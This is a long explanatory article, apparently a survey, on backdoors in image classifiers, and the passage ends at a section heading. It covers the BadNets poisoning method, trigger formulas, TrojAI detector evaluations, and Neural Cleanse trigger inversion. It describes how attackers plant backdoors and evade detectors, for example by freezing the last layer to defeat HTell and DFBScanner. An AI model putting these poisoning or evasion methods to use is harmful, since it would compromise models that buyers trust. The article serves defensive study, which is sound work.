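# Backdoor defence in deployed models: detection, trigger reconstruction, repair, and what can be proved about patch triggers

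## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender try to achieve?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In image classifiers, the trigger is often a sticker or a small patch of pixels. For example, a backdoored road-sign classifier works correctly on ordinary signs but classifies a stop sign with the sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

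Backdoor attacks are a type of data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes them from other poisoning attacks because the attacker must also get the trigger into an input once the model is in use. Most other poisoning attacks require nothing further from the attacker after training.

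The threat exists because few organisations train their models from scratch. They buy them from vendors, download them from public repositories, or adapt a large model that somebody else trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme, concentrated on models that had already been trained. Organisations that obtain models in these ways can seldom see the training data or process.

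### The BadNets attack

The standard attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a user who has an outside firm train a network. The user specifies the architecture, receives the trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and tests the network on images held back for testing. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on these images reaches an agreed level.

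To plant a backdoor, a dishonest trainer copies a random share of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy, and gives it the label he wants the finished network to produce for images with the trigger. He then trains on the originals and the copies together in the ordinary way. Two networks side by side could do the job, one to classify the image and one to detect the trigger, with a last layer to choose between their outputs. But the user has fixed the architecture, so Gu and colleagues investigated whether a single network could learn both functions.

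They first tried the attack on MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. An honestly trained network classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which made the network label one chosen digit as another. The team ran the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, and for some pairs it was slightly below. On triggered images, the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label in at most 0.09% of cases. In a variant where the trigger was meant to raise every digit's label by one, the backdoored network did this for more than 99% of triggered images. The attack worked even when triggered copies made up only a tenth of the training data.

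The user's acceptance test could not have detected this, because no clean test image triggers the backdoor. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner is dark in every unaltered image.

Road signs provided a less artificial test. The triggers were about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the 90% achieved by a network without a backdoor. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it stuck to it, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Part of the effect remained after the final layers were retrained on clean Swedish signs. A backdoored network then had an accuracy of 74.9% on clean images and 61.6%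 on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without a backdoor that was retrained the same way.

An attacker can succeed with far less control than a dishonest trainer has. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few images. Their target was a face-recognition system with around 600,000 training images. They added 57 pictures of people wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses, fewer than one in ten thousand of the training images. The system then identified over 90% of faces with those sunglasses as the person the attacker had picked. At the other extreme, an attacker who has the finished model can edit its weights directly without changing the data.

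### Stamping a trigger and measuring its effect

The running example from here on is a 3×3 white square stamped on 28×28 digit images. It covers 9 of the 784 pixels. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, write the operation down exactly. Let I be the original image, S the 3×3 stamp, and (r, c) the row and column where the stamp's top left corner goes. The stamped image I′ is then

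I′(i, j) = S(i − r, j − c) if r ≤ i < r + 3 and c ≤ j < c + 3,

I′(i, j) = I(i, j) otherwise.

The stamp's pixels replace the original ones inside the square, and the rest of the image is unchanged. The stamp and its position are the same for every image. This kind of trigger is called a patch trigger. All nine values of S are 1 for the white square, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

Many papers write the same thing with a mask m, an array of the image's size that holds 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere:

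x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p,

where x is the image, p the pattern, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. This form has the advantage that m may also take values between 0 and 1, so that a computer can search for a trigger by small adjustments.

The target class is the class the attacker wants the network to assign to triggered inputs. Suppose it is 7, and the defender has 1,000 correctly labelled test digits, 100 of each. If the network labels 990 of them correctly without the stamp, its clean accuracy is 99%. The defender then stamps the white square on the 900 digits that are not 7s. If the network labels 891 of these as 7, the attack success rate is 891/900, or 99%.

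Leaving out the real sevens matters because a harmless network classifies them as 7 with or without a stamp, so counting them would give an attack that does nothing a success rate of about 10%. Some definitions do count them. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole test set, as does Pham and Sun's. With ten equally common classes, a success rate of 50% without the sevens becomes 55% with them, provided the stamped sevens are still classified as 7.

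An average success rate can also hide a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe TrojAI models in which the trigger works only on images of one source class, and others in which it works only at a certain place in the image. If the white square turns every 1 into a 7 and leaves the other digits alone, it succeeds on 100 of the 900 stamped images, or 11%. A defender who looks for triggers that succeed 90% of the time will miss this backdoor, even though it works on every 1. The defender has to measure the success rate for each source class separately to detect it.

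### Triggers that are not patches

A blended trigger mixes a pattern faintly into the whole image. Chen and colleagues compute the blended image as α · k + (1 − α) · x, where x is the original image, k is a picture such as a cartoon, and α sets the pattern's strength. A warped trigger moves the image's existing pixels instead of adding new content. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) shifts them by small amounts with a fixed, smooth distortion. An input-specific trigger differs from image to image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), a second network computes a new pattern for each image.

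That last attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on three standard image collections. The network still classified 88% to 97% of images correctly when they carried a trigger made for a different image. No single pattern works across images, which undermines any defence that looks for one and confirms it on a batch of clean images. The warped trigger is hard to find for a different reason, because it leaves no region of the image for a defender to locate. Pham and Sun exclude general input-specific triggers from their analysis. If the attacker may choose a new pattern for each image, proving that no trigger works is at least as hard as the already difficult problem of proving that no small change to any single image alters its class.

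### What the defender has to work with

Defences differ in when they act. Some clean the training data or change the training procedure, but a defender who receives a finished model cannot use these. Such a defender can examine the model before deployment or examine its inputs afterwards.

*Neural Cleanse*, an early method for reconstructing triggers by Wang, Yao and colleagues, makes the usual assumptions that the defender has the trained network, enough computing power to test and modify it, and a set of correctly labelled samples. This clean set is typically small, which makes the defender's measurements imprecise. With 100 images, an observed success rate of 90% is uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction.

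A defender may have the model's weights or only be able to query it. A defender with the weights can read every internal value and compute how the output would respond to a small change in any pixel. If the model sits behind a company's web interface, for example, the defender can only submit images and record the answers. Most methods in this field need the weights.

The defender does not have the training data, so they cannot search it for poisoned images. They also have no example of a triggered input, and they do not know the target class or even whether the model has a backdoor. Once the model is in service, triggered inputs may arrive, but they are unmarked and mixed in with ordinary ones.

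### Four tasks

To define any of the tasks precisely, the defender must first choose a trigger family, the set of triggers under consideration, and a success rate θ above which a trigger counts as dangerous. In the running example, the family might be every 3×3 patch at every position, with θ at 90%. A 3×3 patch fits into a 28×28 image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions. Each of its nine pixels can take 256 grey values, which gives 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, patterns per position. The family therefore has about 3 × 10²⁴ members, too many to try one by one.

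The first task is detection. Given the model, the defender decides whether any trigger in the family reaches θ for any target class. This can produce both false alarms and misses. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because a badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes resembles a backdoored one. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an untampered network gets them wrong, can also be confused with backdoors. According to Wang and colleagues, an adversarial change made for one image fails on others, while a backdoor trigger works on almost any image. But researchers have also found single patterns that fool untampered networks on many images, so this distinction does not always hold.

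The second task, finding the trigger, takes two forms. In trigger inversion, the defender starts from the model alone, as a buyer might, and produces a pattern and a position, such as nine white pixels in the top left corner, that send most images to one class. In trigger localisation, the defender starts from a suspicious input, such as a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square on it, and marks the pixels that make up the trigger.

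The third task, repair, ends with a changed model on which the trigger no longer works and whose clean accuracy is close to the original's. Either half is trivial without the other: a network that answers at random has no backdoor, and an untouched network has lost no accuracy. TrojAI therefore scored repairs with a product, which it called fidelity:

fidelity = (success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

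If a repair lowers the white square's success rate from 99% to 9.9% and clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, the score is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Only someone who knows the real trigger can compute this score. The TrojAI examiners knew the trigger because they had planted it, but a defender in the field does not know it.

The fourth task is certification, in which the defender proves that no trigger in the family reaches θ. Pham and Sun define this task for patches of a given size. The defender must show that no pattern at any position sends a fraction θ or more of images to a given target class, and the proof may have a stated probability of error. The certificate applies only to the chosen family and threshold. A proof about 3×3 patches does not cover a 4×4 patch or a warp, and if θ is 90%, a trigger that works 85% of the time could still exist.

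### How the tasks bear on one another

A working trigger is the best evidence a detector can produce, because the defender can test it without trusting the method that produced it. The defender stamps the trigger on the clean set and counts how many images change to the target class. A high count does not prove that anyone planted the weakness. Pham and Sun generated triggers with fairly high success rates for some networks that nobody had deliberately backdoored. Such a natural trojan may be as useful to an attacker as a planted one.

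A defender can also detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. Some detectors look for statistical anomalies in the weights. A positive result gives the defender reason to suspect the model, but doesn't show what to filter out of the inputs.

Discarding a backdoored model is often a poor option. Wang and colleagues mention users who are tied to one base model, users whose task is too unusual for another supplier, and users who have the infected model and some test data but not the data to train a replacement. These users need to repair the model. Several repair methods skip detection and treat every model as compromised. Reese and colleagues note that repair always reduces clean accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was sound, and that a backdoored model may keep part of its backdoor. A reconstructed trigger makes repair more precise, because the defender can train the network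 to ignore that pattern and then test whether the trigger still works.

A search that finds no trigger does not prove that none exists. It examines only a tiny part of a family of 10²⁴ triggers, and which part depends on where the search starts and how it moves. A failed proof does not show that a trigger exists either, because the approximations that make a proof feasible can be too coarse to establish a true statement. Pham and Sun's procedure therefore has three outcomes. It returns SAFE if it has verified the absence of a trigger at the chosen rate, UNSAFE if it has produced a trigger that reaches that rate on test images, and UNKNOWN if it has done neither.

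The same caution applies after a repair. If the white square in the corner no longer works, that result covers only that square. Some other 3×3 patch might still reach θ on the changed network, and only a certificate for that network can rule this out.

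## How can a defender tell whether a finished model has a backdoor?

Detectors that do not search for the trigger rely on a side effect of the attack. For example, teaching a network to answer 7 whenever a white square appears changes its weights. If the change has a recognisable form, a defender can look for that form without searching for the square. Such detectors are often fast, and the defender does not have to guess whether the trigger is a patch, a blend or a warp. But an attacker can often remove the side effect and keep the backdoor.

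### Statistics of the weights

The side effect is easiest to see in a network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers h, called features. The last layer then computes a score, or logit, for each class i:

z_i = w_i · h + b_i.

Here w_i is the list of weights for class i, and the constant b_i is the bias. The dot means multiplying weights and features entry by entry and adding the results. The network picks the class with the highest logit.

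Reese and colleagues describe a test of this layer that a team from the University of California, San Diego developed for TrojAI. In most common architectures the features cannot be negative. The target class has to score highest on the features of any image that carries the trigger, whereas an ordinary class has to do so only for its own images. Training therefore tends to build up positive weights for the target class, and their sum stands out from the sums for the other classes.

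The team checked for this with Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose the sum for the digit 7 is 5 and the sums for the other nine digits run from 1 to 2. Then Q = (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. With ten values, a Q above about 0.47 indicates an outlier at the usual 95% level, so the defender would suspect that 7 is a target class.

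The side effect does not always take this form. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar test, which looks for a class with an unusually high average weight. They ran it on models with patch triggers of various sizes, colours and positions. It detected all 72 backdoored GoogleNet models but none of the 72 backdoored PreActResNet-18 models.

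Their explanation starts from the change δ that a trigger makes to the features. The network assigns a triggered image to the target class t if, for every other class j,

(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0.

The first term is the ordinary evidence from the image, which usually counts against t. A larger w_t in the direction of δ or a higher bias b_t, either of which training can produce, can outweigh that evidence. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target class had the largest bias but its weights looked much like those of other classes, so a defender who checked only the weights would miss the backdoor.

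Yu and colleagues built DFBScanner, a detector that uses up to 62 statistics of a model's last layer, including each class's average weight, the length of its weight vector and its bias. It combines them into one score per class and compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean models. In tests on 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. It took about a millisecond per model.

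Other detectors use the whole network. A TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley computed the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of each layer's weights, along with the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The team then passed these statistics to a standard classifier. The method worked less well on larger models. Reese and colleagues suggest that many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor in a large network, whereas a small network needs bigger changes that are easier to spot. They advise caution about the trend because a larger model also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from.

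### Classifiers trained on other models

A defender can also train a classifier to detect backdoors instead of choosing a statistic by hand. The defender trains a collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and uses them as labelled examples for the classifier. MNTD (Xu et al., 2021) works this way. The classifier relies on whatever trace distinguishes the backdoored models from the clean ones, and the defender may never learn what that trace is.

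A simple version of the idea in TrojAI puts all of a model's weights in one list and fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor. A network has far more weights than a defender has example models, so a regression on all the weights could separate almost any set of examples by chance. The method therefore keeps only the 1,000 most informative weights, taken from the 25 most informative blocks.

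This works well when all the models started from the same public model. The defender can then subtract the original weights, leaving only the change made by later training. In TrojAI's eleventh round, which used image classifiers, this approach had a ROC-AUC (AUC for short) of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

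Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because their neurons have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the order of the network's weights but not the function it computes, so an attacker can shuffle a network without affecting its behaviour. On handwritten-digit networks trained from scratch, the logistic regression had an AUC of only 0.54. Sorting the weights within each block by size makes the lists comparable again, and it raised the AUC to 0.87. But sorting also discards the weights' positions. On ResNet image classifiers from the eleventh round, where the positions already matched, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. The defender therefore has to know something about how the suspect model was made to decide whether to sort its weights.

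The classifier may also fail on a backdoor that differs from the ones it was trained on. In one small test, a detector trained on models with one trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern, still reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on models with another, a watermark. But those models were small networks that classified pictures of clothing, and the attacker was not trying to avoid detection. Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter weight patterns to evade this kind of detector.

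### Probing a model without data

Detectors can also test how a model responds to artificial inputs. MM-BD, published in 2024, starts from random noise images. For each class c, it adjusts the noise in small steps to make the margin

z_c − (the largest other logit)

as large as possible. If one class reaches a far larger maximum margin than the rest, MM-BD reports it as the target class. The method needs no real images and does not assume any particular kind of trigger. The trace it relies on is an inflated logit for the target class, and it fails if the attack does not produce one.

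An attack called LOTUS, which divides the images into groups and uses a different trigger for each, seems to have this effect. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that MM-BD caught none of 44 models with this attack. Across 1,350 backdoored models with many kinds of attack, MM-BD caught 35.1%, with false alarms on 19.4% of clean models. The researchers, largely the same group behind DFBScanner, were promoting a competing method, although they did retune MM-BD's threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture.

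HTell tests a model without using any images. It feeds random feature vectors directly into the head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores, and averages the probability that each class receives. With a clean head, the averages should be fairly even, so each of ten classes should get about 10%. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so more of the random vectors land there and that class's average rises. For one set of ten-class models, HTell flagged a model as backdoored if any class averaged more than 17.9%.

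The random vectors have to resemble the features the network normally produces. For networks whose features are never negative, HTell draws values evenly between 0 and 1. For most others, it draws them from a bell curve centred on zero. On EfficientNet models, HTell caught 96.8% of backdoors with the bell curve, compared with 62.5% with the even spread.

The detector HTell caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking 13 milliseconds per model on average. It is described as data-free because the defender needs no images, but its thresholds were set using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models of known status. A defender whose model has an unfamiliar architecture would have to train more of these models.

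Both HTell and DFBScanner have a serious weakness that follows from the inequality above. An attacker can train a clean model, freeze its last layer, and train only the earlier layers on poisoned data. The last layer's weights w and biases b are then exactly those of a clean network, so neither method can find anything unusual in them. Only δ can change, so the earlier layers learn to turn the white square into features that a clean last layer already classifies as a 7.

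Yu and colleagues tried this attack on both detectors, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, and DFBScanner's fell to 11.7% and 2.5%. The two papers report different side effects. In the DFBScanner experiments, the attack lowered clean accuracy by more than two percentage points and the attack success rate by eight or nine. In the HTell experiments, it lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and did not reduce the attack success rate. An attacker may therefore be able to avoid detection with almost no loss of clean accuracy or attack success.

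Feeding in the random vectors one block earlier restored HTell's detection rate to about 90%. However, the attacker in this experiment had frozen only the head. An attacker who expected this change could try to freeze the earlier block too.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

Most detectors have been tested mainly by the people who built them. The largest public exception is TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services. IARPA's short description of the programme, *TrojAI*, lists four main contractors, including ICSI and the research institute SRI International. Separate organisations, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did the testing.

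The programme ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided each round's models into a training set, a test set and usually a holdout set. Teams received the training set but never saw the test set. They had to send their detectors to NIST as packaged software, which ran on machines without internet access. This stopped teams from inspecting the test models by hand and adjusting their answers.

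The testers also tried to rule out easy solutions. During training, they stamped triggers on images from outside the source class but kept the correct labels, so that the network would learn to output the target class only when the trigger appeared on an image from the source class. Some models had up to four triggers. In others, the trigger was a colour filter over the whole image, so there was no patch to find.

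At first the main score was cross-entropy, which is a detector's average penalty across models, so lower is better. If the detector gives a model a probability p of having a backdoor, the penalty is −ln p if the model has one and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. One that gives a clean model a 90% probability receives a penalty of 2.30 for that model, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches 100%.

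Scoring by cross-entropy rewarded teams for hedging. Reese and colleagues report that early detectors were often right about which models had backdoors but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and teams spent a lot of time trimming extreme answers. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. The two scores can differ sharply. In the eighteenth round, ICSI's weight statistics had an AUC of 0.72 on malware classifiers, so they ranked the models better than chance, but their cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than answering 50% every time.

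### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

The main alternative to weight analysis in TrojAI was trigger inversion. The table gives AUCs from several rounds for ICSI's weight statistics, the logistic regression on raw weights, and the best other result that Reese and colleagues list beside the regression.

| Round | Task | Weight statistics | Logistic regression on weights | Best other result |
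|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game playing | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game playing | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

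Weight analysis did well in most of these rounds, but in the thirteenth the logistic regression did no better than guessing. That round used object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, won with an AUC of 0.926. The round had 185 test models, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

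Round 10 had also used object detectors, and there the logistic regression did as well as any other method. The difference is probably due to how varied the models were. Round 10 had two architectures and a single dataset, so a classifier trained on the example models saw test models much like them. Round 13 mixed several architectures and datasets, and teams had only 121 example models. ODSCAN was less affected because it looked for a working trigger in each model.

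Weight analysis also lost its speed advantage in round 13. ICSI's software processed all the models in the first malware round in about ten minutes, but took 34 hours in round 13, where it computed singular values for many weight blocks. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds per model.

Trigger inversion also won two of the text rounds, with a method called PICCOLO. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

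### Overfitting and transfer

A detector can overfit by learning peculiarities of the example models, or because its developers tune it to the test set. Teams in TrojAI could submit a new version about every twelve hours and see its score, so they could slowly improve their results on models they had never seen. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. The testers also made the training sets smaller over time, from 1,000 models in the first image round to one clean and one backdoored model in some later rounds. This pushed teams to find methods that did not need many similar examples.

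BARBIE, a 2025 method that looks for unusual behaviour in the later layers, did poorly on new models in the HTell experiments. It caught 88% of the backdoored models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues had trained each clean model from scratch with a different random starting point, and they suspect that this made the models too varied for BARBIE. A detector that learns what clean models look like from a narrow sample may mistake ordinary variation for tampering.

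Methods also transferred poorly between domains. A team from SRI International used the same method in five rounds, a classifier that reads histograms of each layer's weights and singular values. Its AUC was 0.98 on game-playing agents and 0.88 on object detectors, but 0.77 on language models for several tasks, 0.68 on image classifiers and 0.67 on detectors of malicious PDF files. The team fitted a detector to each round, so these figures show that backdoors left a much weaker trace in the weights in some domains. Reese and colleagues add that moving a technique to a new domain took the teams considerable work even when the basic idea stayed the same.

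Detectors sometimes transferred much better within a domain. Another SRI detector measured how strongly a game-playing agent's decisions reacted to small changes in what it observed. It had an AUC of 0.99 in a game where the agent has to avoid lava, and 0.98 in a randomised version of the game without further tuning.

### How researchers usually test their defences

TrojAI's precautions are unusual. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on the tiny images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection with 1,000 classes.

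The papers also often tested easy attacks. Most used simple, visible patches and attacks that change the labels of poisoned images. Few included clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and are harder to notice in the training data. Almost none included adaptive attacks. This is a serious gap, because freezing one layer is enough to make HTell, which otherwise catches nearly every backdoor, miss about nine in ten.

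Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with selected defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The defences' performance depended heavily on the dataset, model and attack, and dropped substantially in the harder settings. They criticise papers for reporting too little about how much computation a defence needs and what it does when there is no backdoor. Buyers most need to know what a defence does when there is no backdoor, since most of the models they check will presumably be clean.

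By these standards, the HTell and DFBScanner papers are better than most. They cover many attacks, report false alarms and include an adaptive attacker. But their largest images are only 64×64 pixels, and the researchers set the thresholds using models they had trained in much the same way as the test models.

### Detection after quantisation

Researchers usually test detectors on models with 32-bit weights, but companies often deploy quantised versions to save memory and computing time. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of 256 values for 8-bit weights, or one of 16 for 4-bit weights. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested how quantisation affects five defences. They used one backdoored ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and one for GTSRB, with a 3×3 white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger.

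At full precision, only Neural Cleanse detected any backdoors, and it detected both. After 8-bit quantisation, no defence detected either backdoor, although the attack success rate stayed above 99%. With 4-bit weights, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but not in the CIFAR-10 model, whose clean accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%.

We can learn little about quantisation from the failures of the other four defences, because they had already failed at full precision. Three of them look for poisoned or triggered images, but the tests used only clean ones. The fourth, Fine-Pruning, is a repair method, but Pandey and Ye used part of it as a detector that flagged a model if more than 0.1% of its neurons were inactive on clean images. They did not measure whether Fine-Pruning could remove a backdoor from a quantised model, so their experiment does not show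 how well repair works after quantisation.

Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small trigger can make the model predict. In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the trigger it found for the target class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1 across classes. In the 8-bit model, the size was 27.9 for every class, so none stood out. Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding, which creates flat stretches and jumps where the search needs a smooth gradient.

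Identical values for all ten classes suggest that the search got no useful information from the model. The 4-bit test supports this reading. In that test, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights but did the calculations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Neural Cleanse worked on the model that had kept its accuracy. A defender with only an 8-bit model could therefore try converting its weights back to floating point before the search. If a full-precision copy exists, it is safer to check that first, as Pandey and Ye recommend.

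Detectors that do not need gradients may avoid the problem. Yu and colleagues tested two of them, HTell and DFBScanner, on 40 backdoored 8-bit models and 20 clean ones. HTell caught 39 of the backdoored models and DFBScanner caught all 40, with no false alarms. The attacks planted the backdoor by flipping a few bits, mostly in the last layer, which is the layer these detectors examine. A poisoned 8-bit model with a frozen last layer would be much harder to detect.

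### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. In a public repository the share is presumably far lower, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a company screens 1,000 models, of which 5 have backdoors, with a detector that performs as well as HTell did in its main test. The expected numbers are:

- backdoored models flagged: 0.9903 × 5 ≈ 5
- clean models flagged: 0.0211 × 995 ≈ 21

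The company gets about 26 alarms, of which 5, or 19%, are correct. A model without an alarm is very probably clean if the attackers have not adapted to the detector. With MM-BD's figures from the same research, the company would catch about 2 of the 5 backdoored models and flag 193 clean ones, so about 1% of alarms would be correct.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5%. Even confirming that a detector achieves this rate is hard. HTell's rate of 2.11% comes from 9 false alarms on 426 clean models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%, which would mean 10 to 40 false alarms among the company's 995 clean models. An AUC does not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold the company uses, because it summarises the ranking over all possible thresholds.

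A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a first step. HTell would need about 13 seconds to process all 1,000 models. Neural Cleanse took more than a day for a single large model with 200 classes, so a thousand such models would take years on one machine. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to select suspicious models and trigger inversion to check them. In this example, the company would run trigger inversion on 26 models. However, it would never check a backdoored model that the weight analysis missed. If all five attackers had frozen the last layer, HTell would probably flag at most one of their models, and the company would spend its time searching for triggers in clean ones.

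## How is a trigger reconstructed from the model alone?

In trigger inversion, the defender keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a candidate trigger until it works, using only clean images. This reverses the attack, in which the attacker picks a trigger and trains the weights to respond to it. Most methods build on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019.

For each class, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to that class, then checks whether one class needs a far smaller change than the others. Making a clean network classify every handwritten digit as a 7 takes a large change, such as painting a 7 over the original. In the backdoored network of the running example, nine white pixels are enough. The smallest change that works for the target class can never be larger than the attacker's trigger, because the trigger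 is itself such a change.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

The search has two unknowns, the mask m and the pattern p in the stamping formula x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p. The mask has one value per pixel, shared across colour channels, and the pattern has one value per pixel in each channel. For a 28×28 grey image, the search therefore has to find 784 + 784 = 1,568 numbers, each between 0 and 1.

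For a candidate target class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the m and p that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images x. Here f is the network, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, −ln of the probability that the network gives to class t. It is near zero when the trigger works and large when it does not. The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask values, known as the L1 norm. The constant λ sets the price of each pixel.

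Suppose t is 7 and the network gives an unaltered 3 a 0.1% probability of being a 7. The loss is then 6.9, with an empty mask. The white square raises the probability to 99%, which cuts the loss to 0.01 but uses nine pixels. Painting a 7 over the digit also gives 99% but uses 100 pixels. The totals depend on λ:

| Change to the image | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
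| White square | 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.01 |
| Painted 7 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 100.01 |

With λ at 0.01, the white square has the lowest total. If there is no penalty for changing pixels (λ = 0), it ties with the painted 7, and if the penalty is too large, leaving the image unchanged has the lowest total. Neural Cleanse therefore adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger keeps working on more than 99% of the clean images.

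The search uses gradient descent. Each step computes how a small change in each mask and pattern value would affect the total, then adjusts all the values slightly to lower it. The defender repeats the search with each class as the target, so a digit classifier needs ten searches, which produce ten masks.

### The outlier test

Every search produces some trigger, even on a clean network, because a large enough change can turn any image into any class. The defender needs to know whether one mask is abnormally small. Suppose the ten searches give these sizes:

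| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 48 | 55 | 58 | 66 | 51 | 60 | 8 | 45 | 53 |
| Distance from median | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 46 | 9 | 1 |

The median size is 54, halfway between 53 and 55. The second row gives each size's distance from it. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 6. The anomaly index, as *BELT* (2023), a paper on evading such defences, writes it out, is

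|smallest size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

For data that follow a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 estimates the standard deviation. The index for class 7 is therefore 46 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 5.2. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it reports class 7 as the target. Class 4 has the next highest index, at 1.3, and its mask is larger than the median.

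The test uses medians because an outlier barely moves them. The standard deviation here is about 16, mostly because of class 7 itself, so that class is only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang and colleagues describe a value above 2 as having a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That probability applies to each class separately, so false alarms can add up in a model with many classes. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of harmless classes would fall below the cut-off, or 29 in a model with 1,283 classes. The curve is only a rough guide, but *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that a threshold of 2 sometimes produced very high false-positive rates.

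### How well it works on small patches

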